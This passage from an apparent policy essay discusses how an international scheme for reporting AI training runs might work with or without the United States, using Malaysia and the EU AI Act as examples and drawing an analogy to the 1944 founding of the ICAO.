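Without the United States, members could not threaten to cut off chips, but they might still be able to use access to the European market as leverage. If the Commission agreed to exchange the notices it receives under the AI Act for hosts' records, it would learn where the runs took place and could check the declared figures. Malaysia would learn who was training models in the country, and could also ask for technical help and test results.

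A group that includes the United States but not China can offer chips, but it may look like an alliance against Beijing. After the San Francisco signing, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Malaysia, which has profited from its neutrality, would find it easier to join a scheme that China could enter later on the same terms.

Trager and colleagues see advantages in starting small, since a few aligned countries can agree faster and trust each other with more information. In 1944, 52 governments took just over a month to negotiate the convention that created the International Civil Aviation Organization. One great power, the Soviet Union, stayed away and joined only in 1970. But the United States, which built most of the world's airliners, was a member from the beginning. An AI scheme without the United States would have a much weaker start, so it would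 make sense for a host to join only if the duties involved little more than paperwork.
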